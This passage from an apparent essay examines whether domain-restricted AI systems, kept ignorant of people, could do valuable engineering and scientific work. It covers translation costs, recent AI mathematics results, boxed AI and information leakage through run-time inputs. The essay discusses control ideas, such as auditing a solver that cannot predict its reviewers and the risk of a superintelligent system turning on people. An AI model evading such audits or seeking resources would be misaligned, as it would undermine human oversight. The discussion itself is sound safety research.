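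Even then, the agents would be general-purpose models. Removing the county's name from a prompt doesn't remove what the model has learned about counties, so it may still match the task to a familiar kind of job and fill in the usual conventions. Someone would have to train a restricted system to find out what it could do with the fully abstract version.

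## Are restricted systems confined to a narrow band of work?

Nobody has trained such a system, but the findings so far allow a fairly strong argument that it would be of little use. The argument has four premises:

1. Most engineering and planning tasks arrive full of institutional specifics.
2. In most of these tasks, nobody can replace the specifics with values or rules stated beforehand.
3. Where somebody can replace them, doing so costs nearly as much as doing the task.
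4. The work that people can pose abstractly is a small part of the total value.

If all of this is true, domain-restricted systems are confined to a narrow band of work. But "narrow" could mean few tasks, few hours of work, or little economic or scientific value, and these measures can give very different results.

Abstract work looks fairly broad if one counts tasks and narrow if one counts hours. In the sorting of O*NET tasks, 15 of 32 (47 per cent) needed at most a value from institutions, but the Australian graduates spent only about 16 per cent of their hours on calculation, simulation, data analysis, design and coding. Hours can also understate the value of this work. In Chile's school meals auction, the calculation took a computer about three minutes, and the model's developers credited it with some 40 per cent of the savings, or $16 million a year.

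### Whether the specifics can be replaced

In the kinds of work examined so far, most tasks do seem to involve particular regulations, budgets or organisations. Even designing a steel beam requires safety factors that a national body chose. But compliance and procurement exist largely because institutions do, so they are a biased sample of technical work.

Biomedical research is a more mixed case. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) divides it into scientific research, research direction, clinical practice and oversight. The scientific part includes developing techniques, running experiments and modelling biological systems. The rest involves funders, project managers, patients, physicians, regulators and legislatures. A restricted system could model a protein without information about any of them, but it couldn't run the whole programme. Drexler notes that law and institutional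 rules typically require human oversight of experiments on living subjects, so oversight is part of the task.

The claim that nobody can replace the specifics is doubtful if it means most of them, but probably true if it means all of them. The New Zealand team turned about 80 per cent of the text it worked on into rules, and 22 of the 32 O*NET tasks need no more than a value or a rule. But if four clauses in five are computable and a design has to satisfy ten clauses chosen at random, the chance that all ten are computable is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so most designs would need somebody to interpret at least one clause.

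Interpretation often yields a number that the solver can use for the rest of the job, so the need for it is less of a problem than it seems. Cases are harder when nobody can state the specifics beforehand because they appear or change during the work. A drainage code rarely changes during a project, for example, but a crane can break down at any time.

### What translation costs

Whether translation costs nearly as much as the task depends mainly on how often people can reuse it. Let F be the hours it takes to put a set of rules into a form the solver can use, and H the hours a person needs to do one job by hand. Let r be the hours people still spend on each job when they have the solver, for example supplying data and settling questions of judgement. Over N jobs, the solver reduces the human work to this fraction of what it was:

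(F + N × r) / (N × H)

It starts to save time when N exceeds F / (H − r).

If the six experts in New Zealand worked full time for six months, they would have spent about 6,000 hours translating their rules. As an illustration, if checking a building by hand takes 40 hours and 15 of those remain when software applies the rules, the time saved would equal the time spent on translation after 240 buildings. Translating the rules and checking with software would take about 150 times as long as checking by hand for a single building, but only about 40 per cent as long for 5,000 buildings.

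Further reuse hardly helps, because the fraction can never fall below r/H, which is 37.5 per cent here. After thousands of runs, translation adds almost nothing to the fraction, and what remains is the work people must redo for each run. Airlines do well by this measure because they reuse the same rule code for every schedule. The Westinghouse schedulers did badly because most of their time went on finding constraints, many of which would have been out of date by the next batch of orders.

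A general-purpose AI system could do much of the translating. If it cut the experts' 6,000 hours to 600, the break-even point would fall from 240 buildings to 24, and many smaller jobs would become worthwhile. It might also reduce r by reading drawings and asking the client about missing data. The premise about cost would then be false for a large amount of work.

But an AI system that can find the constraints and write them out may also be able to solve the problem. A separate restricted solver would be worth adding only if it were much better at engineering or much safer.

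Drexler describes a design service that works roughly as follows. A conversational interface turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description. A second component converts the description into a formal specification. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, and a shared library stores useful results for later jobs. For example, a client might want a pumping station that doesn't disturb the neighbours. The second component could turn this into a limit of 35 decibels at the property line after 11 p.m., and the core could try different pumps and enclosures until a design met the limit.

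The core in this example needs no information about neighbours, but Drexler's plan doesn't depend on withholding that information. He wants predictive models of human approval and disapproval to help guide the design, so that it includes the features people expect and avoids the ones they would hate. Kumar and Garrabrant want to leave such models out. Drexler relies instead on components with bounded tasks, none of which tries to optimise the state of the world.

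Developers who wanted an ignorant core could combine a fairly weak translator with a very strong solver. The translator would need to read regulations about as well as existing AI does, while the solver could be far better than any person at engineering. No single component would have both superhuman planning ability and detailed knowledge of people. This seems the best answer to the cost premise, but it fails if the translator passes on more than the solver needs. Drexler observes that a component can't transfer information it doesn't have, but this translator would have plenty. Somebody would have to inspect the specifications, and that time would count towards r.

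### The value of the abstract part

Hubinger worried about STEM AI's limited range of uses, but thought that purely scientific work, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could produce larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. In his view, a system that performs few tasks could still be worth building.

Hubinger saw a more serious gap in what STEM AI could do for AI safety. If developers want their first advanced AI system to help make the next one safe, STEM AI is a poor choice, because it is supposed not to think about people at all, including how to align AI with them. It could even make matters worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Hubinger suggested directing it towards applications that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular person's brain on a computer), but he was unsure how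 much this would help.

Garrabrant discussed the same question in a public conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant thought it possible that developers could build a highly capable system that only solves physics problems, that this system would be safer than one that models people, and that its work would be enough to save the world. He didn't think all three were likely to be true together, but he thought the chance was high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

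Shah was somewhat more pessimistic on each point. He accepted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, shows that some superhuman science is possible without human models. But he would bet against training good scientific reasoning in general this way, because a system can learn reasoning from people much more easily than it can rediscover it through something like evolution. He also expected such systems to be uncompetitive. He preferred iterated amplification, in which people with AI assistants break problems into parts and oversee how a new system learns to solve them. He estimated offhand that this was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

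Much of the disagreement between Shah and Garrabrant was about oversight. Shah was more optimistic that people could supervise a system that models them, so he saw less reason to accept the restriction. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Neither had evidence about how much of the world's useful work a restricted system could do, and Garrabrant didn't want to spend the conversation on that question.

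It is hard to say how much of a project's value comes from the abstract part of the work, such as structural calculations. A hospital needs both a permit and sound beams to treat patients, so its whole value could be credited to either the paperwork or the calculations. It is more useful to ask how much value a better solver would add.

A restricted system could add a great deal in medicine. If nine in ten candidate drugs failed in trials, and better models of the body reduced this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if modelling took up few hours and regulators worked no faster. In Chile, by contrast, a perfect solver would have added almost nothing. The value of a restricted system therefore depends heavily on how far existing methods fall short, which a count of tasks or hours doesn't show.

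### AI results in pure mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of valuable work that depends on almost no institutional detail. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a one-sentence request to its AI model Claude had led to a new bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The bound was a by-product of Claude's unsuccessful attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. By comparison, each task in the PLE engineering benchmark came with 61 files on average.

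The same month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a model's solutions to ten open problems. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 in computation at the company's commercial rates. People then used the model to write the papers, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

A much larger set followed on 6 October, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds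 more results on major math problems* that most were also responses to a single prompt given to a single agent. There was about one family of results for every eleven problems, so the model presumably failed on many of them, even though they were posed abstractly.

Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which can be stated in one sentence, is that every zero of the zeta function other than the negative even integers has a real part of 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it in a day.

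In December, OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. OpenAI released six papers, totalling about 465 pages, and a Lean proof. According to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the Lean proof covers the central result but not all of the papers' further conclusions.

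These results are strong evidence against the premise that abstract work has little value, at least if scientific value counts. They are also the opposite of the Westinghouse case, because stating the problem took a sentence or two and nearly all the work was in solving it.

Even here, awarding prize money depends on an authority. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, under rules that its president describes as drawn up "in a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its decision does not affect whether the theorem is true, whereas a bridge cannot open to traffic until it is approved.

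### How far the mathematics carries over to engineering

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If Yudkowsky is right, that should include much abstract engineering, since software can test a circuit layout or the weight of a tower.

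But engineering tests are usually less definite than proofs. If a simulator scores 10,000 equally good wing designs with random, independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the top-scoring design will typically look almost 4 per cent better than it is, because it received the most favourable error. A stronger solver that searches more designs will find even more favourable errors. A sound proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it never accepts a proof of a false theorem, however long the search.

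Someone also has to check that the test is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The certifiers describe these checks in a joint announcement reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). A pumping station has no such agreed statement. If its specification omits flooding, a design can pass every test and the station can still flood.

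Physical work may also require experiments. In one online discussion, a participant argued that an AI system could design a fusion rocket from general principles, much as a chess program chooses moves without considering anything outside the game. Another replied that existing simulations aren't good enough for this, so the system would have to learn from experiments, and that a good design must allow for the weaknesses a real factory will produce in the metal. This limit on abstraction doesn't depend on institutions. A restricted system could receive measurements of the metal, but somebody would have to make them.

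The mathematical results show that abstract problems can be valuable, but they also came from general-purpose models or their unreleased successors, so a system trained only on abstract material might not have been able to solve the same problems. Alpöge, a mathematician, writes in his announcement of the Riemann proof that he guided the work towards the right setting before Claude overtook him.

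Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would help the case for restricted systems, because the abilities they lacked would be ones that general systems lacked too. But the engineering benchmarks are evidence against this possibility, since the best agent scored slightly better on letters and reviews than on optimised designs.

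### Whether a boxed AI must know the human economy

Another online exchange concerned a stricter restriction proposed by a researcher known as davidad. He suggested training a boxed AI, one cut off from the outside world, only on material that would be equally likely in a very different universe. In his example, the AI's makers are octopus-like minds made of organosilicon, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate theory of the atom.

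One participant thought a boxed AI could safely learn about human technology, and perhaps the human economy. A critic replied that this was incompatible with davidad's standard, since a chemical industry would look quite different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model. The critic gave the example of making faster computer chips, for which the AI would need to know in detail how existing chip factories work, which tools are available and what counts as a working processor. An unrestricted AI agent could go on to design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The critic thought only a few very narrow pieces of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics. The first participant conceded that the loss of performance might be a big concern, but still wanted to test how much a boxed AI could do.

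The critic seems right that davidad's standard would exclude even the steel beam, because the steel's strength depends on how atoms behave in this universe. But a domain-restricted system doesn't have to meet that standard. Its developers could teach it ordinary physics and the tolerances of existing chip-making machines, which are physical facts even though companies chose them, and leave out the companies, the land and the permits.

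However, this less strict boundary leaks information. A catalogue of machines for sale, with prices and delivery times, reveals quite a lot about the society that makes them. If developers exclude the catalogue, the system may design a chip that no factory can produce. The range of work it can do therefore depends partly on how much developers let it learn about the economy.

### Supplying specifics at run time

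Developers could also keep details about particular institutions out of the training data and supply them only when a job needs them. For work on a pipe, for example, the system would receive the county's rules for that pipe. Its operators would then restore it to an earlier saved state, as Drexler recommended.

The more a solver receives, the more work it can do and the more it can find out:

| What the solver receives | Work this makes possible | What the solver could learn |
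|---|---|---|
| Single values | Sizing pipes and beams | Very little from one job |
| Yes-or-no answers from a rule evaluator | Crew schedules, parking layouts | The outline of the rules, after enough queries |
| The text of the rules | Much of the design work under building codes | What officials worry about |
| The whole project folder | Cost reports, replies to reviewers | The names, habits and disagreements of the people involved |

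Supplying rules at run time could make a restricted system much more useful. In the earlier scoring of civil engineers' tasks, such a system could do 35 per cent of the tasks with values alone and 65 per cent if rules got full credit. It would also be easier to keep up to date, because nobody would have to retrain it when a county revised its manual.

The amount of information also grows quickly as outputs become more detailed. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 10,000 queries to a rule evaluator reveal at most 10,000 bits, and usually far fewer because many answers are predictable. A flow rate given to three figures carries about ten bits. A 200-page manual with 3,000 characters a page carries about 600,000 bits, assuming very good compression to roughly one bit per character.

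These figures don't measure danger. In his conversation with Shah, Garrabrant used the information a system shares with human behaviour as a rough guide to whether the system models people, but warned against using it as the actual test. One sentence about which inspector never checks the foundations might do harm, even though a million bits of rainfall tables probably wouldn't.

Reading the manual also requires language. Drexler's example is that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without language, which suggests that a system trained only on physics would stay ignorant of most human affairs. A system that can read a county's manual has lost much of the protection this ignorance provides before the job begins, because it learned from text written by people. Restoring its saved state removes the manual, but the system can still understand the next one. Supplying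 values and rule evaluators instead of the manual avoids this problem, but somebody has to prepare them.

How much this matters depends on the solver's abilities and aims. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman system with no knowledge of people would be unable to turn on them successfully. He was much more worried about a vastly more intelligent system, which might want resources, start learning about the outside world and understand people very quickly. A project folder would give such a system a head start on that learning. The same folder would be a much smaller risk with a weaker solver that had no goals of its own.

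Developers could also choose what information to supply based on the harm it might do. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument depends on the solver being unable to predict what its reviewers will miss. A solver would learn little about that from a drainage code, but could learn a lot from the county's past review comments. A restricted system could design the drain with the code and without the comments, but someone else would have to answer the county's letters.
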